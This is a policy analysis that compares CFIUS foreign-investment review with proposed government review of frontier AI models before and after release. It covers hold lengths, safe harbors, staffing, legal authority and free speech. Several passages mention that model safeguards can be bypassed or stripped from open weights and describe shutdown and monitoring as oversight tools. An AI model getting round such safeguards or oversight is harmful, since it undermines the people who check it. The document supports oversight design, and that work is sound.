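CFIUS reviews few deals that have already closed, but these cases are often serious. Presidents prohibited four deals between May 2024 and January 2026, and three of them had already closed. One involved a cryptocurrency mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which CFIUS learned about from a public tip. The others were the purchase of Jupiter Systems, a maker of video equipment, and HieFo's purchase of chip assets from Emcore. MLex (2026) reports that the HieFo order cited access to Emcore's technical knowledge and the possible diversion of its chips away from the United States.

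### Why companies file voluntarily

CFIUS's power to call in a deal "never expires", according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But under the regulations, once three years have passed since closing, only the committee's chair, the Treasury Secretary, can start a review that the parties have not requested.

Buying a company without clearance therefore leaves the buyer with a permanent risk. The buyer may spend years combining the two businesses and then have to separate them, and may find the company harder to resell or borrow against. Filing removes most of that risk, because a cleared deal gets a safe harbor.

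Suppose a filing costs a buyer $200,000 in fees and legal work, and a forced sale would cost it $5 million. Filing makes financial sense if the chance of a forced sale is above 4 percent. For an ordinary deal the chance is far lower, since CFIUS considered thousands of deals in 2025 and requested nine filings. For a Chinese company buying a supplier to the Air Force, it could be much higher.

Together, the threat of a later review and the offer of a safe harbor therefore encourage buyers to file risky deals but not harmless ones, without CFIUS having to list every risky deal in advance. But buyers have to judge the risk correctly, and Jim Secreto, a former CFIUS official, told The Wire China that the private sector "rolls the dice all the time" on whether CFIUS will call.

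### Musical.ly, Grindr and Jupiter

Three Chinese purchases show how long the government can take to act.

| Purchase | Closed | Government action | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical.ly, by ByteDance | November 2017 | Order to sell, August 2020 | 2 years 9 months | New American ownership, January 2026 |
| Grindr, by Kunlun | January 2016 | Agreement to sell, May 2019 | 3 years 4 months | Sold, June 2020 |
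| Jupiter Systems, by Suirui | February 2020 | Order to sell, July 2025 | 5 years 4 months | Still unsold in August 2026 |

In 2018, ByteDance merged Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, into TikTok. CFIUS began a review the following year. In August 2020, President Trump gave ByteDance 90 days to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, the deadline passed, and the Biden administration did not enforce the order.

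Congress passed its own law in 2024 requiring the sale of TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement. TikTok signed agreements with three investors in December 2025, according to Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). The deal closed on January 22, 2026, a day before a ban was due to take effect. The three investors together own 45 percent of the American business, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026).

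The longer a product stays in use, the harder it is for a president to carry out a threat to remove it. TikTok's new ownership came more than eight years after ByteDance bought Musical.ly, and by then TikTok said it had 200 million American users. A ban in 2017 would have inconvenienced some teenagers, but by 2026 it would have taken a major source of news, entertainment and income from much of the country.

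Grindr is a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. Kunlun, a Chinese games company, bought 60 percent of it in January 2016 and the rest in 2018 without filing with CFIUS. In 2019 CFIUS told Kunlun that its ownership was a security risk. Kunlun agreed to sell by June 2020, so the President did not have to issue an order.

Kunlun had paid about $245 million for Grindr and sold it for about $608 million. A forced sale can still be profitable, especially if the business is growing and the owner has a year to find a buyer. But Reuters reported in 2019 that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to users' private messages and HIV status. The sale could not undo that access, though Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

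Suirui, a Chinese videoconferencing company, bought Jupiter Systems, a California company with about 30 employees, for $7.5 million. Jupiter's equipment shows many video feeds on one large wall of screens, and every branch of the U.S. military has bought it. The Wire China, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Suirui thought the deal was too small to report and that dealing with CFIUS could be expensive.

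CFIUS first tried to contact Jupiter on March 27, 2024, but its emails bounced because the chief executive had left. The companies filed a notice in October. CFIUS told them in December that the purchase posed a risk, and it rejected the notice in January 2025 because the companies had answered questions late. They then stopped cooperating, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026). Treasury opened a review on its own initiative on April 7, and President Trump ordered the sale 92 days later.

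The last review therefore took about as long as the statute normally allows. Most of the delay came earlier. CFIUS did not contact Jupiter until four years after the purchase, and another 376 days passed before it opened its own review.

### Enforcing the Jupiter order

The July 2025 order gave Suirui 120 days to sell. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, the second time to February 3, 2026, but Suirui missed it, and the government sued six days later. The Justice Department said the suit was its first to enforce a presidential order under Section 721, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order Under Section 721* (2026).

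The complaint accuses Suirui and Jupiter of failing to engage seriously with CFIUS. The companies replied that they were trying to sell but also needed approval from the Chinese government. They also argued that the threat could not be urgent, because the government had waited so long to act.

The judge sided with the government on May 26 and put Jupiter under a *receiver*, an outsider who runs the company for the court. According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the judge found that the risk came from Suirui's control of Jupiter, so the government did not have to prove misconduct. The companies have appealed.

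Suirui kept control of Jupiter for 322 days after the order, though according to Paul, Weiss (2026), restrictions immediately limited access to Jupiter's source code, computer systems and buildings. The dispute was still unresolved in August, when The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* described Jupiter as close to bankruptcy. Loyaan Egal, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent* (2026), attributed the slow pace partly to the case being the first of its kind. A second case might go faster, but a determined owner could still delay it in court.

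### What a forced sale costs and what it cannot undo

The Justice Department acknowledges in its complaint that abandoning a deal before closing is generally cheaper than unwinding it afterward. In Jupiter's case, much of the cost fell on the American business the government wanted to protect. The Air Force suspended purchases from Jupiter after the order, although another part of the Defense Department was buying from the company again by December. In June the receiver projected that Jupiter would run out of cash by mid-July.

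A buyer can offer a low price when everyone knows the owner must sell. According to court filings, Suirui rejected an offer of less than $10.5 million from NanoLumens, an American company, though NanoLumens described the talks as limited and exploratory. The Chinese government could also obstruct a sale that Washington had ordered. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company.

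Information is harder to recover than a factory or a block of shares. The order to divest Jupiter Systems required its Chinese owner, Suirui, to destroy or transfer Jupiter's source code and other intellectual property, according to *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary. Even if officials inspect Jupiter's servers in California, they cannot easily prove that nobody kept a copy in Beijing.

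Insiders disagree about whether Suirui got the code. Jupiter's former head of sales told The Wire China that Suirui gained access to the company's entire system in 2024. A current manager told the court that Suirui had not sought engineering or software data. When asked in court about a breach, a CFIUS official said she could not answer without discussing classified information.

Some knowledge had clearly reached Jupiter's Chinese subsidiary by then. The subsidiary grew from no staff in 2020 to 33 people by 2023, most of them in hardware research, and it applied for 11 Chinese patents. Those engineers would keep what they had learned even if the California company were sold. In the Ohio case, the Air Force could get its supplier back after a forced sale, but the rival state might still have the sensor designs.

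### Which AI releases can be undone?

Officials would usually find an unfiled AI release much more easily than an unfiled deal. A developer that launches a model to the public has to advertise it, so officials would know on the first day. They would still need to learn about private uses, such as a developer licensing a powerful model to a few customers without announcing it.

Undoing the release is the harder problem, and the answer depends on who holds the model's weights.

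| Kind of release | What officials could still stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted for selected partners | The partners' access | What they had already learned or produced |
| Hosted for the public | Everyone's access | Users' saved answers and any stolen copies |
| Published weights | Official downloads and some hosting services | Every copy already downloaded |

The developer of a *hosted model* runs it on its own systems and can switch it off for every customer, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The developer can also take smaller steps, such as closing suspicious accounts, blocking one kind of request or repairing a safeguard. These would usually be better first responses because harmless users could keep using the model.

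A shutdown does not erase what users have already obtained. A criminal who spent three days using a model to find 40 flaws in banking software would still have the list after the model went offline. Officials could warn the banks, but only if the developer had kept records that revealed the problem.

Review after release can therefore partly replace a release hold for hosted models. Suppose developers launch ten hosted models in a year, and one needs an 18-day shutdown. A 30-day hold on each model would cause a total of 300 days of delay, compared with 18 days offline. But a day offline does more damage than a day of delay because customers may have built products around the model. And if one of the ten models could help someone cause a disaster in its first week, the 300 days of delay might be justified.

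Reviewing a model after release works best as a substitute for reviewing it beforehand when harm builds slowly, the developer monitors use closely, and someone can act within hours. A model that could quickly help with an irreversible attack would still need review before release.

If a developer has already published a model's weights, the government could order it to remove the files and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model. That might slow the model's spread, but it would not affect private copies or services abroad. Law-abiding users would be the most likely to stop using the model, and a criminal group could keep its copy and remove the safeguards.

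For open-weight models, a later review can limit new downloads and help potential victims prepare, but it cannot replace a release hold.

According to Axios, the federal framework excludes open models, so officials get early access only to models that a developer can still withdraw after release. They may not test an American open model until it is public.

A staged release could reduce that problem without a complete hold. A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for 60 days, watch for serious misuse, and then publish the weights. Customers would get the model immediately, and officials would see how people used it while the developer could still shut it down. Some risks would appear only after users could modify the weights, so testers would also need to try removing the safeguards during those 60 days.

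### Could an AI safe harbor last?

The CFIUS safe harbor is durable because its main exceptions depend on the parties' conduct. CFIUS generally cannot reopen a case just because circumstances have changed. In the Ohio deal, the clearance would still stand if relations with the buyer's country worsened two years later, or if the sensors became essential to a new missile.

The same promise would be risky for an AI model. A developer could answer every question honestly, pass every test, and then learn in the third week that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards. Customers might also connect the model to tools testers had not considered that make it better at hacking than anyone expected. If only dishonesty or broken conditions could end the safe harbor, the government would have to leave the dangerous model online or use a power the safe harbor did not cover.

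A safe harbor with an exception for any new weakness would be almost worthless, because users find weaknesses in every widely used model. Developers would then have less reason to volunteer for review, which is already a problem under Executive Order 14409 because it offers no safe harbor.

A more useful AI safe harbor would be narrower. It could cover one version of a hosted model, with the safeguards and tools that officials had tested, for 12 months. During that time, officials could reopen the case only if new evidence showed that the model had crossed a published danger level. Unless an attack was already under way, the developer would normally get a few days to fix the fault before officials could restrict access. A new administration could not reopen the case just because it disagreed with an earlier decision to accept a known risk.

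Published weights would need different terms because the developer cannot repair copies it does not control. The government would give up little by giving the developer lasting protection from a withdrawal order, since such an order would have little effect after the first downloads. But the original review would have to be much more careful and assume that users would remove the safeguards.

The protection would also have to bind every agency that could restrict the model, including the Commerce Department. The President could tell them to respect a clearance, but a later president could withdraw that instruction. Only Congress could give developers protection as durable as the CFIUS safe harbor.

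## How long a CFIUS-style review would delay an AI model

A review before release delays every model that goes through it, including the harmless ones. The delay matters more when a developer replaces its models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, 153 days later. A hold as long as a CFIUS review and investigation would have taken up more than half of that time.

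### Five holds and one release cycle

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since 2024. Multiplying that rate by the length of a delay gives a rough measure of the progress that the public has to wait for.

The table applies five holds to Fable 5.2, as if Anthropic had submitted the model on the day it actually released it.

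| Hold | Comparable period | Share of the 153 days | New release date | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Government access under Executive Order 14409 | 20% | December 9, 2026 | 1.2 |
| 45 days | CFIUS review | 29% | December 24, 2026 | 1.7 |
| 90 days | Review and investigation | 59% | February 7, 2027 | 3.5 |
| 120 days | All CFIUS stages, with the one extension | 78% | March 9, 2027 | 4.6 |
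| 195 days | CFIUS case with one refiling | 127% | May 23, 2027 | 7.5 |

Fable 5.2 scored five points above the previous record, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. At the average pace, a five-point gain takes about 130 days. If Anthropic alone had to wait and its rivals improved at that pace, a 45-day hold would use up about a third of its lead. After a 195-day hold, Fable 5.2 would come out about 2.5 points behind them. If every American developer had to wait equally long, the order among them would stay the same, though developers in China could still catch up.

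A hold of constant length would not slow the rate of improvement. If every model were held for 90 days, Anthropic's releases would still come 153 days apart and the index would still rise by 14 points a year, but the public would be using models about 3.5 points behind the newest finished ones. With a 195-day hold, a developer would finish its next model 42 days before it could sell the current one, and might then skip releasing the older model.

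### What these figures leave out

A hold on release lets research continue, because the developer can use the finished model internally and train the next one while officials test it. Losing income and customer feedback may slow that research somewhat, but the hold's main effect is to widen the gap between what the company can use and what everyone else can. A review before release also does little about risks inside the company. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for evaluations throughout development and after release. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model even during development if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

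The government's tests can also overlap with the developer's own. Rasser proposes a 30-day review that would run largely in parallel with the attacks developers already stage against their own models before release. If a developer still had 20 days of such work to do when it submitted a model, a 30-day hold would delay the launch by only 10 days. A 195-day hold would still delay it by 175 days, so overlap removes a larger share of the delay when the review is short.

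It also requires officials to accept a version that may still change, but the federal framework reportedly favors near-final models. A developer could submit an earlier version and let officials repeat a few tests on the final one, but a late change might invalidate much of what they had learned.

The index is a rough measure. Progress comes in jumps when developers release models, so a 30-day hold might postpone a large improvement or none. The pace could also change. At 20 points a year, a 90-day hold would equal 4.9 points of progress instead of 3.5. The index also measures general ability with a single score, which may rise slowly while hacking ability rises fast, or the reverse.

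### A small update and a large jump in hacking ability

Suppose a developer submits two models on the same day, under a rule with CFIUS's two 45-day stages. One is an update to a model the government cleared three months earlier. It handles spreadsheets better, and its results barely change when testers spend four days repeating the earlier hacking tests. The other is a new model that breaks into a simulated power company's network in 60 percent of attempts, up from 15 percent for its predecessor.

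If the reviewers worked as CFIUS does, the update would probably come out on day 45, about six weeks after testers had finished with it. CFIUS has little incentive to finish early. The only performance measure in CFIUS's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027 is the share of cases that meet the statutory deadlines, so a review that ends on day 5 counts the same as one that ends on day 45. CFIUS scored 100 percent on this measure every year from 2021 to 2024.

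The new model would go to the second stage. Officials might propose conditions on day 60, the developer might finish a better safeguard on day 75, and a second round of tests might succeed on day 88. The developer could then release the model on day 90. If those tests failed and the rule allowed refiling, as CFIUS does, the case could last until day 195.

A shorter first stage would speed up the review of small updates without reducing the time available for harder cases. For example, if the first stage lasted 10 days and the second lasted up to 80, the maximum would still be 90 days. If the government received 20 filings a year and only four needed the second stage, the other 16, all small updates, would be cleared within 10 days.

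| | 45 days, then 45 | 10 days, then 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Small update | 45 days | 10 days |
| Model with the hacking jump | 90 days | 90 days |
| Total delay for all 20 filings | 1,080 days | 520 days |

Ten days is plausible for an update because testers would mainly look for differences from a version they already knew. Rasser makes a similar argument for a 72-hour emergency review, in which officials would check one reported fault against results they already had. A developer's first model would have no earlier results to compare with, so it might need the longer stage even if it turned out to be harmless.

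The time saved also depends on how many filings go to the second stage. CFIUS investigated 55 percent of notices in 2025. If agencies sent the same share of small updates to the second stage, and every case took the maximum time allowed, the average update would wait 54 days, longer than CFIUS's whole first stage. This is another reason to make agencies justify a longer examination in writing.

The long second stage is easier to justify if somebody uses the time to prepare for the model's release. Suppose the new model finds flaws in equipment that power companies use, and manufacturers need 60 days to repair them. If the power companies and manufacturers got access on day 30, the repairs would be ready when the public got the model on day 90. If nobody outside the government had access until day 90, attackers would get the model before the flaws were repaired.

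Rasser would also match the restriction to the danger. Officials might require only a repair and monitoring for a narrow way around a safeguard, while a model with moderate potential for misuse could go on sale with limited access and better records. After a 72-hour emergency review, officials could impose temporary measures but would owe the developer a full written decision within 30 days. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June, so the 30-day deadline alone would not guarantee a quicker return. The milder measures might have kept the models partly available.

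### How many cases, and how many reviewers

CFIUS had the equivalent of 123 full-time Treasury staff in fiscal year 2025, according to its budget document. It received 347 filings in 2025, almost three for each Treasury employee. But these employees also monitor old agreements and look for unfiled deals, and the count leaves out reviewers at the other eight agencies. For 2026, CFIUS has funding for 138 Treasury staff and a budget of about $46 million, of which it expects to recover $21 million from filing fees.

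The number of AI cases is harder to estimate because Executive Order 14409 does not publicly define a covered frontier model, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If each replaced its main model as often as Anthropic replaced Fable 5, the government would review about 12 models a year.

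CAISI had roughly 30 staff in July 2026, according to Rasser. That would be 2.5 people for each of the 12 models, about seven times as many per case as the Treasury has for CFIUS. But CAISI has since lost staff, and the comparison doesn't account for the center's other duties or for the NSA, which may have many more testers.

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $30 million, mostly because they cover different things. In a letter asking for more money, House members (2026) separated the center's share from the rest of NIST's AI budget. IFP, a think tank that estimated CAISI's needs in May 2026, added a federal loan.

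| Amount | What it covers | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation to CAISI for fiscal year 2026 | House members |
| About $15 million | That allocation plus part of a two-year loan | IFP |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal year 2027 | IFP |
| About $30 million | All CAISI funding since 2024 | Rasser |
| $55 million | NIST's AI research and measurement, including CAISI | House members |
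| $84 million | Estimated yearly cost of all CAISI's assigned work | IFP |
| At least $100 million | Recommended yearly budget | Sexton |

The best figure for the center's regular funding is $10 million a year. ABC News repeated that figure in November and put it at about one-eighth of the budget of the center's British counterpart. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

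### Why fewer cases may not be faster

CFIUS did not settle a larger share of notices in the first stage of review when its caseload fell. Filings dropped from 436 in 2021 to 347 in 2025, and the number of Treasury staff paid from a special CFIUS fund rose from zero to 69, yet the share of notices that went to investigation rose from 48 to 55 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because Treasury may have moved existing employees onto the fund and the cases may have become harder.

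Testing a model also differs from a CFIUS review because testers have to produce much of the evidence themselves, whereas a CFIUS reviewer can start with documents that the companies and intelligence agencies have written. IFP explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software and tools around it, so testers have to try many setups to find the best the model can do. They then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. A failed test might mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the question was faulty.

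Some of this work needs specialists who are hard to find. Weapons tests may depend on experts from other departments, and classified tests need people with security clearances and a secure facility. Khan warns that agencies do not yet have usable arrangements for sharing this information. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. It concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and money but considers both manageable.

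A longer hold would not help much if officials had no reliable test to run, and the tests are unfinished. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure whether people could lose control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Officials are still getting new tools even in better understood fields. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale published a test of chemistry risks in October 2026, the first from its partnership with CAISI.

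IFP expects tests to last many years once built, which would free staff to run them. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, whose questions need regular replacement. IFP also budgets computing at only 8 percent of staff and overhead costs. If that is right, paying for computers would be easier than finding people who know how to use them. But a review that tried thousands of long attacks on each model could need much more computing.

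A small office can also have long queues in a year with few submissions. Suppose CAISI had three teams of testers and each needed 30 days to examine a model. The teams could handle about 36 models a year, three times the expected number. But if all five developers finished a model in the same week, two of them would wait a month for a team, and their reviews would end on day 60. This is plausible because competitors often rush to respond to each other's launches.

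NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, so CAISI can do this work repeatedly. The total doesn't show whether it could meet a deadline for every model, because CAISI chooses what to test and does not have to decide whether a developer may release it. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would then bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. If developers had to wait for an answer instead, a shortage of testers would lengthen the delay.

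### Would every update need a new filing?

The estimate of 12 models a year counts only major releases. If the same five developers each filed monthly, they would make 60 filings a year. If they filed weekly, they would make 260, not far below CFIUS's caseload. If a developer finished an update every month and each was held for 45 days, each update would be ready 15 days before the previous one was released.

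Khan points out a related gap in OpenAI's proposal. It requires developers to publish safety reports but doesn't specify whether they are due for each model, every year or after a material change. For filings, material change is the most sensible of these triggers, but the rule has to specify which earlier version developers should compare an update with. Suppose an update needs a filing if it raises the success rate on a hacking test by at least five percentage points, and a developer's monthly updates each add two points. If the developer compared each version with the one before, it would never have to file, even though the rate would rise by 24 points in a year. If it had to compare each update with the last version officials had fully tested, it would file for every third update, or four times a year.

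The rule should also cover changes to a model's tools and safeguards, since giving an old model better hacking tools might increase the danger more than a new round of training would. A developer could run the required tests whenever it changed the model's training, tools or safeguards, and send officials a short notice if the results stayed below the limit.

If a developer discovers that users can get around a safeguard, a 30-day hold on the fix would leave the public exposed for another month. The developer should be able to install the fix at once and report it afterward, as long as the fix makes no other significant change to the model. Officials could then test the updated version while people used it.

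CFIUS's Known Investor Program suggests a way to shorten repeat reviews. A government office could keep a file on each developer's security, testing methods and earlier results, so that a new filing would only need to describe what had changed. This would help established developers most. Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's proposal to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier market, and companies with no file would face the longest reviews.

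## Arguments for and against using CFIUS as the model

Only a few proposals for AI oversight cite CFIUS as a model. Several others contain similar rules without mentioning it, and the most prominent plans of 2026 are modeled on regulators of aircraft, medicines or stockbrokers instead.

### Who has proposed it

In their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), four senators from both parties proposed requiring developers to get a license before releasing a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They listed four possible overseers: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency body that "could be modeled on" CFIUS. They thought an interagency body could draw on each department's specialists while keeping the departments coordinated, but they did not choose among the four options.

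The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced in the U.S. Congress that December, used the same computing threshold but would have placed the review in a new Commerce Department office instead of a committee. The bill is now defunct.

*To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model* is a Wall Street Journal opinion article republished by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. It praises President Trump for removing rules that held the industry back, but warns that advanced models already carry out cyberattacks and could next help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

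The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) borrows only written findings and notice to Congress from sanctions and foreign investment law. Rasser, De Mooy and Sexton recommend some rules that resemble those of CFIUS but do not compare them to CFIUS.

Using CFIUS's existing powers to oversee AI is a separate idea from using CFIUS as a model. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranked it among the somewhat less promising options.

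### The case for copying CFIUS

Under CFIUS, both sides know the process before a dispute begins. On June 12, 2026, officials reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals, according to the Atlantic Council. A White House official told Politico that the administration had first spent hours begging the company to cooperate. Neither side had a rule for how long those talks should last or who would settle the dispute. Section 721 and its regulations specify both for foreign purchases.

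The two stages let officials clear ordinary cases first and spend longer on difficult ones. CFIUS can also approve a deal with conditions, which it does more often than presidents block deals. The senators' framework applied the same idea to AI. A low-risk model could get a license for open release, while a riskier one might get a license only for vetted customers or limited public use.

The Commerce Department reached similar terms in June. In his letter lifting the export controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organizations could use Mythos 5. A CFIUS-style review might have produced these terms before launch, when no customer depended on the models, if government testers had found the fault in time.

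CFIUS also makes clear who is responsible for the result. A president who prohibits a deal must announce it, and senior officials must sign a certification to Congress when CFIUS clears one. Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to sign anything at the end of a review.

CFIUS's record also suggests that security reviews can coexist with an open market. Heifetz and Grotto describe its purpose as keeping sensitive technology from malign foreign actors while attracting desirable investment, and the United States remains the world's largest recipient of foreign investment. But nobody can count the deals that investors never proposed because they expected trouble in review. Much of CFIUS's predictability comes from detailed regulations and decades of cases, which an AI review would lack at first.

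### Does the President have the authority?

Section 721 does not cover an American company's release of its own model, and probably no other law authorizes a mandatory hold.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered three laws that a president might use to make pre-release testing mandatory. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject such stretched readings. The Defense Production Act took more analysis:

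- Title I lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense.
- Title III lets the President encourage production of critical goods through loans and grants.
- Title VII includes powers to gather information from companies and to set up voluntary arrangements among them.

Ball and Frazier concluded that none of these clearly lets the government compel a developer to hand over a model. CFIUS's powers are also in Title VII, under Section 721. Congress had to write a long, separate section to cover foreign takeovers, which suggests that the rest of the title contains no general power to hold up private business.

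Bullock was more optimistic, ranking the Defense Production Act, the emergency powers act and export regulations among the particularly promising authorities for overseeing AI. The two views may not conflict, since oversight can be much less restrictive than a hold on release. For example, an order to report test results is easier to justify than an order not to release a model.

Export control law is also an uncertain legal basis. Rasser notes that it is unsettled whether the law applies when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the shutdown on June 23. It argued that the order went beyond what any law allows and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch decides matters of great economic or political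 importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs.

Congress can supply the missing authority to impose a mandatory hold on AI models before release, as it did for CFIUS, which had no power to block anything for its first 13 years. Lack of authority is therefore a strong objection to a hold created by executive order, but a weak one to a hold created by a new statute.

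### Would a release hold restrict free speech?

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. CFIUS rarely faces this problem because buying a factory is not speech. Reviewing AI models before release could raise it, because models produce text and some developers publish their models' weights.

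Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably does not, but they still classify limits on open release, or on access to a hosted model, as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

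Those protections would affect the timetable. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censorship system must put the burden of proof on the censor, restrain a film only for a short, fixed period, and lead to a prompt court decision. A 30-day hold with quick access to a judge might meet that standard. Section 721 would be a poor guide because it allows months of review and shields the President's findings from the courts.

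The government could answer that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into a bank's network, and not the opinions it expresses. That argument is strongest if the law covers only a few physical or technical dangers. The 2024 bill barred officials from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. CFIUS has no such limit, because Congress left "national security" largely undefined. Kilcrease (2023), testifying before a congressional commission on China, recommended a stronger legal check on "possible CFIUS mission creep". A vague mandate is riskier in a review of speech than in a review of investments, so an AI law should copy the bill's closed list of risks.

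### Can a system for judging buyers judge models?

CFIUS examines a particular buyer's identity, allies and likely intentions, whereas an AI reviewer mostly needs to know what a model can do, no matter who uses it. Officials who are good at tracing a company's hidden owners may not know how to test whether a model can design a pathogen.

The difference partly favors AI review. Nobody can check before the sale the prediction that the Ohio buyer "might" stop supplying the Air Force. A claim that a model can break into a certain kind of network is easier to check, because the developer and the government can both run the test. They may still disagree about the method, but both can reproduce the evidence.

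Reviewers also need a baseline to compare a test score with. The 2024 bill required officials to set one, based on how capable a person would be of creating the same threat without an advanced model. Suppose 5 percent of volunteers can complete a dangerous laboratory task using textbooks and search engines. A model that raises the figure to 6 percent adds little danger, while one that raises it to 40 percent adds a lot. CFIUS makes a similar comparison when it asks whether the Air Force could buy its sensors from someone else.

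CFIUS's skills would be useful for one part of an AI review, choosing who gets early access. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations have such access, though the government has not published the criteria for choosing them. To decide whether a power company or a software firm should receive a powerful hacking model, officials would need to ask ordinary CFIUS questions about who owns the company, whom it works with and how well it protects secrets. The agencies could screen the partners while technical staff tested the model, so neither job would delay the other.

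De Mooy also points out that some dangers come from many models working together, sharing memory and using tools. A review of one model at a time could miss them. CFIUS also examines one deal at a time, though President Biden told it to consider related investments together. An AI law could likewise require developers to submit the tools and agent software they plan to sell with a model. Combinations that customers put together later would be much harder to review.

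### Would presidents favor their friends?

Under CFIUS's rules, the President decides the hardest cases, and officials, most of whom the President can dismiss at will, decide the rest. In a James Madison Institute commentary, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) warns that a similar power over AI would let an administration extract concessions from developers. The government might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

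Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with the models' politics, which turned registration into licensing. The same outcome is much less likely in the United States, because developers there have independent courts and constitutional protection for speech. But CFIUS also gained wide powers over time, and the U.S. Steel case shows that an election can affect how a president uses them.

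Favoritism is a bigger danger in AI review than in CFIUS because there are so few AI developers. Most CFIUS filings are too obscure for a president to notice, but nearly every AI case would be politically visible, and the President may personally know the chief executives of all the leading AI companies.

Rasser replies that favoritism is already possible and that a formal process would reduce it. By his account, the June shutdown followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had bypassed the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order came within about a day. Earlier in the year, a senior Pentagon official had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive a liar. The security concern may have been sound, but outsiders had no independent finding to check. Sexton asks whether a similar report about an OpenAI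 model would have led to a similar order.

This reply supports having a process but not giving the President the final decision. Rasser himself would avoid much of CFIUS's structure. His agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and it would have to issue unclassified findings. Congress would fund the agency directly so it didn't depend on industry fees, and it would close unless Congress renewed it. These protections would help, although fixed terms would offer little protection if courts let a president dismiss the leaders anyway.

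Sexton considers moving the reviews to licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Their distance from the White House could protect them from political pressure, but the developers would be paying them. CFIUS avoids that conflict of interest because its reviewers work for the government. No arrangement removes both risks, so the choice depends partly on whether presidential retaliation or lenient auditing is the greater worry.

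### What if foreign rivals release first?

A hold on American models does not bind developers in other countries. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how quickly competitors used the June shutdown in their marketing. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run without worrying about borders. Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised advanced abilities "without the risk of export controls".

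Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as responses to the shutdown. The shutdown could have affected only their timing and advertising, because developers need much longer than a few days to build such models. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Low prices and open weights were attracting customers well before June. OpenRouter's users also don't represent the whole market, because many companies buy directly from American developers.

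A scheduled hold would probably damage trust less than a sudden shutdown because, as Rasser argues, companies can know its cost in advance and account for it.

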